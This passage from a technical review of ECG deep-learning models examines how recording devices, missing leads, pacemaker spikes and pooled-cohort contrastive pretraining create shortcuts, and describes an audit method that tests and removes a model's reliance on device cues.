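Part of the loss is unavoidable, since one lead contains less information than twelve. But with one random lead, the seven other models lost as much on rhythm tests (0.276) as on the rest (0.271). An irregular rhythm is usually visible in any single lead, so much of that loss probably comes from the change in input format. Coppola and colleagues also point to the 2021 PhysioNet Challenge, where teams trained models specifically for two leads and the scores changed by less than 2%, although that contest covered only conditions that doctors define by the ECG.

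A further experiment kept the information the same and changed only how RELAY represented a missing lead. With all twelve leads, the trained versions performed almost identically, with AUROCs of 0.964 to 0.966 on six diagnoses in Brazilian data. When leads were missing, filling them with zeros in both pretraining and testing lowered the AUROC by 0.056 to 0.064 compared with leaving them out. Using zeros only in pretraining lowered it by 0.005 to 0.012, so most of the loss came from using zeros in testing. Without random lead selection in pretraining, the AUROC was 0.018 to 0.039 lower. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between models, which differ in size, training data and design, but it covers only one architecture.

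The patch's electrodes match no standard lead, so the team also tested the same recording in each of the available lead inputs in turn. The AUROC of one model, ST-MEM, ranged from 0.500 in the lead III input to 0.820 in the V4 input. ST-MEM scored slightly higher than RELAY in its best positions, but a developer would need labelled patch recordings to find them.

The cut-offs transferred even less well. Coppola and colleagues chose cut-offs on hospital ECGs so that 90% of people without atrial fibrillation would test negative. On device recordings, four of the other models flagged almost everyone. On handheld recordings, RELAY detected 98.7% of cases, but only 41.4% of people without atrial fibrillation tested negative.

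All the ECGs used to train the diagnostic models had twelve leads, so the models could not have learned to associate the number of leads with a diagnosis. The large shift in one direction therefore suggests that an unfamiliar format can change everyone's score even without a shortcut. This makes the direction of a change weaker evidence of a shortcut than the example of hospitals A and B might suggest.

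### Training on one hospital lead

Developers who know which device they are building for can train on the matching hospital lead. Safdar, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated algorithm for single lead electrocardiogram signal analysis using deep learning*, trained a separate network on each of the twelve leads. The networks classified ECG images as normal or diseased, mainly to detect atrial fibrillation. The test recordings came from the same collection of handheld-device ECGs that Coppola and colleagues used.

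At first, accuracy was only 40–45% on leads I and III. The team then matched the sampling rate and amplitude, flipped upside-down recordings, split each 30-second recording into three parts, and combined the predictions for the parts by voting. Lead I then reached 81.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.81. Accuracy on lead aVR was only 30.7%, because its waves normally point downwards while those from the device point upwards. The aVR network flagged about 96% of the cases but also about 90% of the normal recordings. The team did not test this explanation by reversing the sign of aVR, which would have been a simple check.

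The reported percentages fit a test set of 47 diseased and 145 normal recordings. Calling every recording in such a set normal would be right 75.5% of the time, so the 81.8% accuracy is an improvement of only 6.3 percentage points. The team also chose each network's cut-off on the test data, which can inflate accuracy. A version that analysed the voltages directly, instead of pictures, had an AUROC of only 0.51 on lead I.

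The training data also contained a possible shortcut. PTB-XL had few cases of atrial fibrillation, so the team added about 1,700 ten-second pieces from a Chinese collection, CPSC-2018, but took no normal recordings from it. The added pieces made up about a sixth of the diseased class. A network that learned only to recognise the Chinese recordings would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on data with the same mix. Recognising them would not improve results on the handheld test, but the experiment does not show whether the networks learned to do so.

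Karabayir and Akbilgic are generally optimistic about transfer between hospital systems, but they also think transfer to wearable devices needs more research.

### How missing leads could become a shortcut

The number of leads can become a shortcut if a developer mixes hospital and device recordings in the training data. This is inferred from the mechanism, not shown by experiment. Suppose 1,000 hospital patients have twelve-lead ECGs and 30% of them are ill, while 1,000 people with a handheld recorder have one lead and 5% of them are ill. Filling the missing leads with zeros gives every handheld recording eleven flat traces. The network could then separate the two groups without analysing a heartbeat, and predicting illness from group alone would give an AUROC of 0.72, as with hospitals A and B.

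The mistake would matter most for incomplete hospital recordings. Coppola and colleagues note that a lead filled with zeros looks the same as one from a detached electrode. A seriously ill patient with several loose electrodes would then resemble a healthy handheld user and receive a lower score. Missing leads could also be associated with illness, if staff often record the sickest patients with fewer leads.

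*Lead-agnostic Self-supervised Learning for Local and Global Representations of Electrocardiogram* (2022) notes that two of the six limb leads contain the same information as all six. A developer could therefore replace leads III, aVR, aVL and aVF with zeros without losing information, so any change in the output would come from the format. To test for a shortcut, the developer would compare a model trained on the mixed collection with one trained on data where missing leads were equally common in sick and healthy people. If flat leads lowered the scores much more in the model trained on the mixed collection, that model would have learned the association between missing leads and health.

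Reconstructing the missing leads would remove the flat traces. *ImputeECG* (2026) does this by keeping all recorded readings and filling only the gaps with a network's predictions. But if the reconstructed waves are smoother than real ones, or lack a machine's usual noise, a model could identify the device from them as reliably as from the flat traces.

### Pacemaker spikes

A pacemaker sends short electrical pulses to the heart, and each pulse can appear on the ECG as a narrow spike. The spike is an artifact in the sense that the heart did not produce it, but it is also clinical information. Like a chest drain in an X-ray, it reveals a treatment, usually for a slow heartbeat or a conduction fault. For a model that detects paced rhythm, the spike is a proper sign of the condition. For one that detects atrial fibrillation, it indicates a patient at higher risk but does not show the present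 rhythm.

Graf, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Pacemaker Artifacts on Deep Neural Networks for ECG Classification*, took a network trained on 2.3 million Brazilian ECGs and tested it on recordings from an American collection. They formed four groups of 541 ECGs, matched for age and sex: atrial fibrillation with a pacemaker, atrial fibrillation without a pacemaker, a pacemaker without atrial fibrillation, and neither.

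| | No pacemaker | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Cases found | 63.0% | 42.3% |
| People without atrial fibrillation who tested negative | 95.0% | 95.7% |

The network missed 312 of the 541 atrial fibrillation cases with a pacemaker, compared with 200 without one. It did not produce more false alarms, so it was evidently not treating pacing spikes as a strong sign of atrial fibrillation. It could have treated them as a sign against atrial fibrillation, which would explain the missed cases. But lowering every paced patient's score by the same amount would not change the AUROC within that group. The network must also have become worse at distinguishing paced patients with atrial fibrillation from those without it.

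Pacing itself could explain the missed cases, since it can make an irregular heartbeat regular and change the P waves. Graf and colleagues estimated how much each part of the signal contributed to a result and found that the P wave in lead V1 was especially influential in these cases. They also suggest that pacemakers may have been rarer in the Brazilian training data.

The experiment compared different patients, so it does not isolate the effect of the pacing spike. It also grouped patients by diagnosis code, and someone with a pacemaker code may not have been paced during the recording. A more direct test would erase the spikes from paced ECGs and leave the heartbeats unchanged. If the output changed, the model would be responding to the spikes themselves; otherwise, the heartbeats altered by pacing would be the more likely cause of the errors.

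The spike's visibility also depends on the equipment. Graf and colleagues note that low sampling rates and heavy filtering make pacemaker pulses hard to detect. The same patient could therefore have clear spikes in one hospital's recordings and none in another's. A model that relied on the spikes would lose accuracy when moved from the first hospital to the second, even though the pacemaker would still be clinically relevant.

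### What harmonisation and augmentation can remove

Harmonisation means converting recordings from different sources to one format, which corrects mismatches that would otherwise ruin a model's output. In *AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality*, for example, the researchers converted 189,433 ECGs from 500 to 400 readings per second and from microvolts to millivolts to suit an existing network. Without the change of units, every voltage would have been 1,000 times too large.

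Upsampling recordings to a common rate does not make their sources indistinguishable, because interpolation cannot restore the high frequencies that a low sampling rate has removed. Reducing every recording to the lowest rate would hide that difference, but it would also remove real detail. RELAY does this, keeping only frequencies from 0.05 to 47 hertz and 100 samples per second, which also removes most mains hum.

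Filtering involves the same trade-off, because stronger filters remove more traces of the recording device but also more signs of disease. The noise removal that Safdar and colleagues used has a boundary near 25 hertz, the cutoff at which the physicians tested by Zhao and colleagues missed many cases of left bundle branch block. The stethoscope model in *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* removes mains interference at 50 or 60 hertz. To hide the country of origin, a developer would have to remove both frequencies from every recording, because filtering only the local one leaves a gap that reveals which frequency was removed.

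Augmentation makes the original cue less reliable but doesn't remove it. *TolerantECG* (2025) adds altered copies of its training recordings, with leads set to zero, noise added, or both. If sick and healthy people's recordings receive the same alterations, flat leads become less informative about disease. In the example of hospital and handheld recordings, having one lead instead of twelve changes the odds of disease by a factor of 8.1 before augmentation. Reducing a random half of the hospital ECGs to one lead lowers that factor to 2.8. Choosing the number of leads uniformly at random from one to twelve, as in RELAY's pretraining, lowers the factor only from 8.1 to 5.8, because few hospital ECGs then have exactly one lead.

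Developers can also augment only for the differences they know about. Adding hum or removing leads would not hide unrecorded differences in how staff place electrodes, or whatever cue allowed the network of Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues to recognise its cohorts. Augmentation leaves the disease rates at 30% and 5%, so any remaining difference between the recordings would still help a network predict the diagnosis.

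## Pretraining on several cohorts at once

In the examples so far, the source helped a network because it was associated with a diagnosis. Much pretraining uses no diagnoses, but pooling ECGs from many hospitals can still introduce a shortcut at that stage. In contrastive pretraining, one of the most common methods, the source can help a network with the pretraining task itself.

### How contrastive pretraining works

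One version of the method needs patients with at least two ECGs, because it trains the encoder to give ECGs from the same patient similar embeddings and ECGs from different patients dissimilar ones. To match a patient's recordings, the encoder has to pick up lasting features of the heart's signal, such as the shape of the waves, which should also be useful for diagnosis.

Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N patients contains 2N ECGs, two from each patient, and a small extra network turns each embedding into a vector z. For ECG i and its partner j from the same patient, the loss is

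ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over every ECG k in the batch except i. The similarity sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability of choosing the right partner from the 2N − 1 candidates, so the loss approaches 0 when the encoder makes the partner easy to find.

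Suppose a batch contains four patients, two recorded in Boston and two in Brazil. For one of the Boston ECGs, there are seven candidates: its partner, two ECGs from the other Boston patient, and four from Brazil. An encoder that detects only the source can rule out the four Brazilian ECGs. With a small τ, the losses are:

| What the encoder detects | Two patients from each cohort | All four patients from Boston |
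|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 7 = 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Only the source | ln 3 = 1.10 | 1.95 |
| The individual patient | About 0 | About 0 |

Storing only the source of each recording, with no information about the heart, reduces the loss by 44% in the mixed batch but does not reduce it in the Boston batch.

### The CAPE experiments

Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues studied the effect of pooling in *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*. Their model, CAPE (Contrasting by Augmented Patient Electrocardiograms), used 5,203,352 ECGs from four cohorts on three continents:

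- 1,106,886 from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston;
- 1,412,012 from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville;
- 1,123,903 from the Brazilian CODE cohort;
- 1,560,551 from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai.

Two European collections, UK Biobank and PTB-XL, served only for evaluation.

Each batch held 512 patients. If batches reflect each of the four cohorts' share of patients, recognising which cohort a recording came from lowers the loss from 6.93 to about 5.64. The team randomly cropped the recordings and set parts of them to zero, but the remaining signal still contains the machine's filtering and noise.

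The team first pretrained one encoder on each of four cohorts and one on all four together. They froze the encoders and trained small heads to predict age and sex, using 10,000 ECGs from one cohort at a time and testing on other ECGs from that cohort. Averaged over five cohorts, the encoder pretrained on all four did best, with an AUROC of 0.955 for sex and an average error of 7.86 years for age. The single-cohort encoders had AUROCs of 0.924 to 0.942 and average errors of 8.19 to 8.40 years.

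The Boston and Nashville encoders beat the Brazilian and Shanghai ones on both tasks, although they were pretrained on fewer patients. Khattak and colleagues suggest that this is because hospital patients have more varied heart signals than the healthier primary-care patients in the other two cohorts. The American cohorts also had more ECGs per patient (8.7 and 5.6, against 2.6 and 3.7), which could also explain the result, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

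In the second experiment, the team compared two encoders pretrained on the pooled data, one with mixed batches and one with single-cohort batches. They trained the heads only on Boston patients and tested them on every cohort.

| Test cohort | In pretraining? | Age error, mixed batches | Age error, single-cohort batches | Sex AUROC, mixed | Sex AUROC, single-cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Yes | 7.9 years | 7.8 years | 0.939 | 0.937 |
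| Brazil | Yes | 24.2 | 8.0 | 0.600 | 0.935 |
| Shanghai | Yes | 14.3 | 7.4 | 0.659 | 0.942 |
| UK Biobank | No | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| PTB-XL | No | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.937 | 0.947 |

With mixed batches, performance dropped sharply in Brazil and Shanghai. Based on the spread of ages and assuming a normal distribution, predicting the average age for everyone would give errors of only about 15 years in Brazil and 12 in Shanghai.

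Brazil and Shanghai were new only to the head, since the encoder was pretrained on ECGs from both, although Khattak and colleagues describe this as a failure on unfamiliar cohorts. The failure did not occur on UK Biobank or PTB-XL, which were not used in pretraining. This fits the loss function, which rewarded the encoder for moving Brazilian and Shanghai ECGs away from Boston ones but never for separating UK Biobank or PTB-XL from Boston. The head then received embeddings unlike any in its training data. The ten heads trained on the same Boston data gave nearly identical errors on Boston patients but very different ones in Brazil, where the 95% interval for the average error ran from 18 to 30 years.

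This failure differs from the shortcut in the Chagas competition. The heads learned from one hospital's data, so they could not have associated a country with an age or a sex. Here a recording's source was a shortcut in the pretraining task, and it did harm by changing the embeddings.

### Evidence that recording artifacts were the cause

The two encoders were trained on the same ECGs with the same form of loss, so the makeup of the batches most likely explains their difference. The recovery alone doesn't show whether the mixed-batch encoder had learned differences between machines or between populations, since single-cohort batches remove the reward for learning either.

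Khattak and colleagues mapped the embeddings with t-SNE, which places similar embeddings close together in two dimensions. When each batch mixed ECGs from different cohorts, the cohorts formed separate clusters, except for Boston and PTB-XL. The Brazilian ECGs split into two clusters that matched the two types of recording device, while Boston's ethnic groups were mixed together. When each batch came from a single cohort, the embeddings did not cluster by cohort.

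The device clusters are good evidence that the encoder had captured information about the equipment, but weaker evidence that equipment explains the whole collapse, because Brazilian clinics with different devices may also treat different patients. UK Biobank also formed its own cluster, yet the heads worked well there, so a visible cluster does not by itself predict failure.

The gap left by the team's own mains filter cannot be the main cause of the errors. This gap is at 60 hertz in American and Brazilian ECGs and at 50 hertz in Chinese and European ones. Yet the errors were largest on the Brazilian ECGs, which were filtered at the same frequency as Boston's, and there was no problem with PTB-XL, which was filtered at 50 hertz.

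The experiment also doesn't show whether pooling cohorts is worse than pretraining on one. Both encoders in the second comparison were pretrained on pooled data, and it included no scores for an encoder pretrained on Boston alone. The comparison does show that mixing cohorts within a batch did harm, and that drawing each batch from a single cohort avoided it.

### What single-cohort batches keep and remove

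Single-cohort batches remove the encoder's reward for learning features that nearly everyone in a cohort shares, such as a common filter or a typical body build. The encoder could therefore, in principle, lose medically useful differences between populations. But it still benefits from features that vary within a cohort, because they help tell patients apart. Heart damage from Chagas disease, for example, is more common in Brazil than in Boston, but only some Brazilian patients have it, so detecting it remains useful.

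Two scores worsened slightly, with sex prediction in Boston falling by 0.002 and the age error in UK Biobank rising by 0.09 years, while every other score improved. But the comparison covers only age and sex, which an encoder could predict well even after losing information about a rare disease. Tests on diseases whose frequency differs between the cohorts would be more informative.

The method may also leave some source cues. In a Brazilian batch, knowing which of the two devices made a recording still rules out some candidates, unless patients often moved between devices. Unlike domain-adversarial training, single-cohort batches do not penalise source information. Training a probe to identify the device from the new embeddings would show how much device information remains.

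### Has more pretraining data improved transfer?

Most benchmarks of ECG foundation models train a new head on each test dataset. The first CAPE experiment did the same, and the mixed-batch encoder ranked first. Anyone choosing an encoder by such a benchmark would have picked the one that later failed in Brazil.

In *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) compare eight foundation models on 26 tasks and acknowledge that all their tests are of this kind. For adult ECG diagnosis, the table compares the fine-tuned models with a small network trained from scratch.

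| Model | ECGs in pretraining | Collections | Compared with the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 10.7 million | 1 | Often better |
| ECG-CPC | 10.7 million | 1 | Often better |
| HuBERT-ECG | 9.1 million | 11 | Generally no better |
| ECG-FM | 1.5 million | 7 | Fourth overall, sometimes level with the leaders |
| MERL, ECGFM-KED | 800,000 | 1 | Generally no better |
| ECG-JEPA | 174,000 | 3 | Often better |
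| ST-MEM | 174,000 | 3 | Generally no better |

Neither the number of ECGs nor the number of collections predicts the result. ECG-JEPA and ST-MEM used the same data, but one scored above the baseline and the other below it, so the training method must matter a great deal. *CODE-II* (2025) likewise reports better results than HuBERT-ECG after pretraining on a collection 30% the size. Coppola and colleagues found that no model was consistently best with twelve leads either.

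Controlled comparisons show a clearer benefit from more data. In *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026) trained the same encoder with five methods that need no labels. Most methods kept improving as the pretraining data grew to 11 million ECGs, but the largest set also added new sources, so volume and variety grew together. Pretraining on either of two sources, each with about 750,000 ECGs, gave similar results.

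Their best method, contrastive predictive coding, trains the encoder to pick out the true continuation of an ECG from other moments in the same recording. All the candidates share a source, so recognising the source cannot help the encoder choose between them. This may be an advantage over mixed batches, but the study did not test for source cues.

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, trained over 120 models, mostly on the Brazilian CODE collection. More data helped on other datasets too, but with diminishing returns. They compared the excess loss, the part above an estimated minimum, at home and elsewhere:

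excess loss elsewhere ≈ K·(excess loss at home)^κ.

The exponent κ averaged 0.27 to 0.47 for pretraining without labels and about 0.13 for pretraining with diagnoses. Halving the excess loss at home therefore reduced it elsewhere by 17–28% after pretraining without labels and by about 9% after pretraining with diagnoses.

The case for variety is less certain. Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenECG*, pretrained models with and without each of six test datasets. Including the test dataset always improved results on it, by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points, with the largest gain on a collection of only 75 recordings from 32 patients. These gains show that familiarity with a dataset helps on that dataset, but they are little evidence about performance at unseen hospitals. *ECG-SSL* (2026), a later study of the same 1.2 million ECGs, nevertheless concludes from such gains that diversity matters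 more than volume.

### Benchmarks that could reveal source cues

A few benchmarks do test a trained head on data from another source. In *BenchECG and xECG*, Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict age from Brazilian ECGs and tested them on ECGs from the United States, Germany and China. ST-MEM had the lowest average error, 8.5 years, although its pretraining set was far smaller than those of ECGFounder and the team's own xECG. None of the pretrained models had been trained to push different patients' representations apart, so the test cannot show whether the CAPE failure is common.

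*ECG-SSL* comes closer by comparing two methods with the same type of encoder: SimCLR, which pulls altered copies of one recording together and pushes other recordings apart, and BYOL, which only pulls copies together. After fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on another, SimCLR averaged an AUROC of 0.740 and BYOL 0.749. The study suggests that SimCLR learns the signatures of institutions, but does not test this. The gap of 0.009 is far smaller than the collapse in CAPE, so mixed batches evidently do not always cause severe harm. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, since it can correct an encoder, while CAPE's stayed frozen.

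*Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) directly measures source information in embeddings. For each ECG from four public datasets, it checks whether its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space come from the same dataset and whether they have the same label for conduction disturbance.

| Model | Agreement on dataset | Agreement on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| HuBERT-ECG, three sizes | 0.81–0.82 | 0.57–0.62 |
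| ECG-FM | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ECGFounder | 0.71 | 0.79 |

If the datasets are equally large, chance agreement on the dataset is about 0.25, so even ECGFounder's embeddings contain much information about the source. The ECG-JEPA tested here is a different model from the one of the same name in the benchmark by Al-Masud and colleagues. It learns by predicting hidden parts of an ECG and is never trained to separate the embeddings of different patients, so avoiding contrastive pretraining does not keep source information out of the embeddings.

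The models with the least source information also diagnosed best, but this doesn't prove that source information caused the others' errors. ECGFounder had been trained on diagnoses, which would favour it on both measures, and some models had been pretrained on the test datasets. The benchmark measures how well the source can be decoded, while Mussabayeva and colleagues test whether ECGFounder relies on the recording device.

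## An audit that tests whether a model relies on the recording device

Mussabayeva and colleagues published their audit, PhysioTRACE, in September 2026. It keeps the encoder, the diagnostic head and the test ECGs fixed and changes only how strongly the recording device is associated with the diagnosis.

### Decodability and transfer as starting points

The audit begins with a probe that predicts the source from the embedding. For ECG i, let q(uᵢ|hᵢ) be the probability that the probe gives to the true source uᵢ after receiving the embedding hᵢ, and let q₀(uᵢ) be that source's share of the training data. Linear Provenance Information (LPI) is the average gain over N test ECGs, in bits:

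LPI = (1/N)·Σ log₂[q(uᵢ|hᵢ)/q₀(uᵢ)].

With three equally common sources, q₀ is 1/3. A probe that always gives the true source a probability of 2/3 gains 1 bit, and a perfect probe gains log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

Mussabayeva and colleagues compared LPI with transfer, the average AUROC of heads trained on one source and tested on another. They did this for three recording sites in PTB-XL, where the heads separated normal from abnormal ECGs, and for three experiments on electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The table gives results for four encoders in each experiment.

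| Data | Encoder | LPI | AUROC at other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | Trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal | 0.007 | 0.706 |
| PTB-XL | Trained only on the diagnosis | 0.034 | 0.894 |
| PTB-XL | ECGFounder | 0.284 | 0.859 |
| PTB-XL | MERL | 0.342 | 0.874 |
| EEG | Trained only on the task | 0.485 | 0.816 |
| EEG | Trained with altered recordings | 0.503 | 0.826 |
| EEG | Trained to fill in hidden parts of the signal | 0.917 | 0.628 |
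| EEG | CBraMod, a foundation model | 0.966 | 0.547 |

The encoders with the most source information transferred worst in the EEG data, but in PTB-XL the encoder with the least source information transferred worst and the two with the most transferred well. Mussabayeva and colleagues conclude that neither measurement can replace the other.

The change of direction between datasets is weak evidence, because the PTB-XL result depends on a single encoder and the EEG test set came from only four people. The PTB-XL encoder, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of its input, scored only 0.720 even at the sites where its heads were trained, so it was weak everywhere and lost just 0.014 at other sites. Among the other six encoders tested on PTB-XL, ECGFounder and MERL had the most site information and the lowest scores at other sites, which is the same direction as in the EEG data.

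Even a consistent relation would not replace a test of reliance, because a model's output head may make no use of what a probe recovers, and accuracy at another site depends on many things besides the shortcut. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as a word's part of speech from a language model's internal representation to measure how much its predictions depended on them. This dependence did not correlate with how well a probe recovered each property.

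### Reversing the association on the same ECGs

The audit fits two linear heads to the same frozen embeddings. It trains the exposed head on the ECGs as the hospital collected them, in which device and diagnosis are associated. It trains the control head on the same ECGs but weights each one by p(y)·p(u)/p(y, u), which makes device and diagnosis independent in the weighted data. Here p(y) is the share of ECGs with diagnosis y, p(u) is the share from device u, and p(y, u) is the share with both.

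Suppose 40% of the training ECGs come from diseased patients recorded on device A, 10% from healthy patients on A, 10% from diseased patients on B, and 40% from healthy patients on B. If disease and device were independent, each combination would make up 25%. The common combinations therefore get a weight of 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, and the rare ones a weight of 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. With these weights, recognising the device no longer helps the control head reduce its training error.

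Both heads then stay fixed while the test ECGs are given new weights. For a chosen association π and the actual shares p̂ in the test set, the weight is

ω(y, u) = π(y, u)/p̂(y, u).

The total for each device and each diagnosis stays the same, so only the pairing changes. If the test set has 25 ECGs in each of the four cells, the 40/10/10/40 design gives these weights:

| Cell | Test ECGs | Weight, original pairing | Weight, reversed pairing |
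|---|---|---|---|
| Device A, diseased | 25 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Device A, healthy | 25 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Device B, diseased | 25 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Device B, healthy | 25 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

A weighted AUROC weights each pair of one diseased and one healthy patient by the product of the two patients' weights. A head that recognises only device A would score 0.80 with the original pairing and 0.20 with the reversed one. A head that uses only signs of disease would score the same with both, if patients on the two devices are equally easy to classify.

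Real patients seldom meet that condition. The sick patients on one device may be sicker than those on the other, and then even an honest head changes its score when the weights change. The audit corrects for this by subtracting the control head's loss. Let D be a head's AUROC with the original pairing minus its AUROC with the reversed one. The excess vulnerability is

G = D(exposed head) − D(control head).

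In the example, G is 0.60 when the exposed head is device-only and the control head is unaffected. For the ECG audits, Mussabayeva and colleagues called a head reliant only if G was at least 0.01 and its 95% interval was entirely above zero.

Zech et al. and Bender et al. also changed only the association, but they trained new networks for every setting. This audit retrains only a small head on saved embeddings, so it can examine a foundation model that only a large laboratory could retrain. Unlike the shuffling test, it also examines the head in question.

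### Finding and removing a device direction

When G shows reliance, the next step in the audit is to find a direction in the embedding that carries it. Training a device probe and removing everything it uses would also remove part of the difference between normal and abnormal ECGs, because the devices recorded different mixes of patients. In the main ECG audit, 82% of the recordings from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other. If the average embeddings of normal and abnormal ECGs differ by Δ, this imbalance alone separates the devices' averages by 0.53·Δ.

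Earlier erasure methods allow for this only in part. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for changing embeddings as little as possible while removing their covariance with an attribute such as the device. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this kind of global erasure with a constraint that applies separately within each class of the task. PhysioTRACE also takes the diagnosis into account when it looks for the device:

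1. Subtract from each training embedding the average for its diagnosis.
2. Whiten the remainder, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
3. Train a linear probe to predict the device, using weights that make device and diagnosis independent.
4. Take the direction u perpendicular to the probe's boundary, and remove it from the full embedding.

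With W for the whitening step, W⁺ for its reversal and μ for the average that whitening subtracts, the removal is

T(h) = h − W⁺·u·uᵀ·W·(h − μ).

In whitened coordinates, this subtracts a point z's component along u. If z is (2, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), that component has length 2, and the new point is (0.8, −0.6). Neither head changes. Applying the formula to a new patient doesn't require knowing the device or the diagnosis.

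The removal then has to pass two tests. It must lower G by more than removing any of 100 random directions with the same share of the variance does. It must also leave ordinary accuracy nearly intact, which Mussabayeva and colleagues measured as the control head's AUROC when device and diagnosis are independent. They required the whole 95% interval for the loss in AUROC to stay within 0.01.

### A check with a planted shortcut

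The team tested the method on a shortcut they had created. The voltages in an EEG depend on which electrodes serve as the reference, and a computer can convert a recording from one reference to another. They made three versions of each recording, each with a different reference, and trained exposed heads on data in which one reference went with abnormal EEGs.

On 185 test recordings, G was 0.20 for encoders trained only on the diagnosis and 0.22 for encoders that also learned to reconstruct the signal. For one normal recording, an exposed head gave a 76% probability of abnormality with the suspicious reference and less than 20% with each of the others. After the team removed two directions, G was within 0.003 of zero for all ten encoders, while removing random directions left it nearly unchanged. Accuracy at familiar and unfamiliar references stayed the same, so an ordinary transfer test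 would not have detected the shortcut.

Unlike in the ECG audits, every EEG in this experiment existed in all three versions, so the differences between versions directly showed the effect of the reference.

### ECGFounder and CLEF-Small

The main ECG audit used 8,888 PTB-XL recordings from 7,237 patients. All came from the two most common devices at one site, the Schiller CS-12 E and CS100 3. With equal numbers of recordings from each device, the device alone would predict an abnormal ECG with an AUROC of 0.77. The odds of a normal ECG were 11 to 12 times higher on one device than on the other, and the reversal inverted that ratio. The team split the patients into five groups, tested on each in turn and averaged the results.

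They examined two frozen encoders. ECGFounder takes twelve leads. In *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings*, Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict 150 labels that cardiologists and technicians had assigned. CLEF-Small takes one lead and has only 448,000 parameters. In *CLEF*, Shu, Charlton and colleagues (2025) trained it on 161,352 Boston patients, using a form of contrastive pretraining that pushes two patients' embeddings further apart the more their scores differ on a standard formula for cardiovascular risk.

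A probe distinguished the two devices among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.96 for ECGFounder and 0.90 for CLEF-Small. The table gives the AUROCs of the diagnostic heads.

| Encoder and head | Natural association | Independent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder, exposed | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder, control | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
| ECGFounder, exposed, direction removed | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
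| ECGFounder, control, direction removed | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| CLEF-Small, exposed | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| CLEF-Small, control | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 |
| CLEF-Small, exposed, direction removed | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.847 |
| CLEF-Small, control, direction removed | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.847 |

For ECGFounder, the exposed head lost 0.065 and the control head lost 0.041 when the association was reversed, so G was 0.023 when calculated from the unrounded losses. More than half of the exposed head's loss therefore came from something other than the association it had learned from. Removing the device direction lowered G by 91%, to 0.002, and made the exposed head's accuracy almost the same under every association. The control head lost 0.004 from the removal, within the permitted 0.01, and the removal passed both tests.

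Removal also compares well with using the control head. When the pairing was reversed, the exposed head scored 0.913 after removal, while the unaltered control head scored 0.895. When device and diagnosis were independent, the two scores were nearly equal. Removal lowered the score by 0.025 under the natural association, where information about the device is useful.

CLEF-Small had a G of 0.060, so it relied more on the device than ECGFounder did, even though the device was harder to decode from its embeddings. This is better evidence than the site comparison that measuring decodability cannot replace testing for reliance, because both encoders were given the same test on the same patients.

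The difference in G may partly reflect CLEF-Small's lower diagnostic accuracy rather than a particular susceptibility to device cues. CLEF-Small uses one lead instead of twelve and is worse at diagnosis, which makes a cue to the source more useful, as in the earlier comparison of sex and diabetes. Suppose an exposed head identified the device perfectly and combined that information optimally with signs of disease that followed the same bell curves as in that comparison. With equal numbers of recordings from both devices and an unaffected control head, G would be about 0.16 at ECGFounder's accuracy and 0.28 at CLEF-Small's. Both encoders had G values far below these, and weaker diagnosis alone would account for much of the difference between the two encoders.

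Removing a direction from CLEF-Small reduced G by 63%, to 0.022. But the control head lost 0.039, almost four times the permitted amount, so Mussabayeva and colleagues refused to certify the removal. The direction evidently carried signs of disease along with information about the device. One possible reason is that the risk formula used in pretraining depends strongly on age, which could differ between the two devices' patients and also helps predict an abnormal ECG.

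After the removal, both of CLEF-Small's heads did better with the reversed pairing than with the natural one. The exposed head rose from 0.805 to 0.847 and the control head from 0.782 to 0.847. The remaining G of 0.022 is the difference between those two gains, so it no longer means that reversal harms the exposed head. A developer who looked only at G would miss that the correction had overshot.

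The CLEF-Small result also shows that the comparison with random directions is easy to pass. The model's device direction beat all 100 random directions while damaging the diagnosis. A random direction in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions barely affects either head, so almost any direction that matters to the diagnosis could beat it. A direction that separates patients by age would have been a harder control.

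### A pair of devices without an association

As a further check, the team ran the audit on ECGFounder with two devices at another PTB-XL site, where the odds of a normal ECG differed between the devices by a factor of only 1.04. When they reweighted the test set as strongly as in the main audit, G was 0.00007.

This confirms that reweighting does not create a positive G by itself. We learn little about the encoder from it, because the exposed and control heads would be nearly identical whatever the embedding contains. There is no association to remove, so the control head's training weights are all close to 1 and both heads learn from practically the same data.

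### What the device stands for

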